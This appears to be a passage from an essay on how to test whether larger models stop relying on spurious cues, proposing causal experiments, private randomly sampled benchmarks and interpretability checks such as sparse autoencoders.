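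To test whether a model understands the effects of its actions, which changing a picture does not do, an experimenter could simulate two towns that produce identical recordings, although wearing shorts causes ice cream sales in only one of them. She would ask each model for a forecast and a recommended action, then carry out the action. A model given only the recordings cannot tell which town it is in, so its best response is to propose a small trial. If larger models propose one more often, or correctly use a written description of the town, critics should become less confident that causal confusion persists with scale. If forecasts improve with size but the advice stays just as bad, advocates should stop treating better prediction as evidence of better decisions.

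The tests should be new and private, since models may have trained on published questions. An independent group should also choose the cues before seeing any model's answers. It could draw 100 at random from a long list and publish every result, so that neither side could report only the cases that favour it. If 30 of the 100 showed a floor, the share in the whole list would probably be between 21 and 39 per cent. The result should shift critics' views if the share is low and advocates' views if it is high, but only about cues like those on the list. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin similarly argue that IQ scores mean little for language models, because in models the scores lack the correlations with other abilities that make them informative about people.

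### Looking inside the model

Researchers could use interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, to find out which cue a model uses even when its answers are right. A model can represent a cue without relying on it, as Fel and colleagues stress, so researchers have to alter the representation and see whether the answer changes. Repeating this test on models of several sizes would show how reliance on the cue changes with scale, separately from how error changes.

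Such methods might also find cues that nobody has named. Fel and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to automate the search on chest X-rays. This second network breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In a test with an artificial confounder, penalising the model for relying on the cues found this way raised worst-group accuracy to its ceiling.

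Methods for interpreting models are not yet dependable enough to settle the dispute. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that claims about a model's workings should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three standards. In one case they cite, a "refusal" feature found using chat conversations did not carry over to web text.

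They also describe a translation model trained on text in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that makes the translation masculine might respond to doctors or to men, and researchers cannot tell which from the training text alone. To find out, they need sentences about female doctors or men who are not doctors. Interpretability therefore does not remove the need for counterexamples in testing, although a few may be enough to identify what the neuron does.

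Results from probes may not apply to fine-tuned models. *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* assigns each feature a number that predicts which of two competing features a classifier will learn. The numbers for probes and for fine-tuned models were only weakly correlated, so fine-tuning may not teach a model to use a cue that a probe detects easily.

The most persuasive evidence would be a successful prediction. Researchers would inspect models of several sizes, publish a list of the cases each should get wrong, and then run a private test. If they found that larger models relied less on the shortcut, and the test results matched, critics should accept that the shortcut had weakened. If larger models answered correctly but researchers found that they still relied on the shortcut, and new cases then produced the predicted errors, advocates should no longer take a falling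 error rate as proof that the shortcut has gone.
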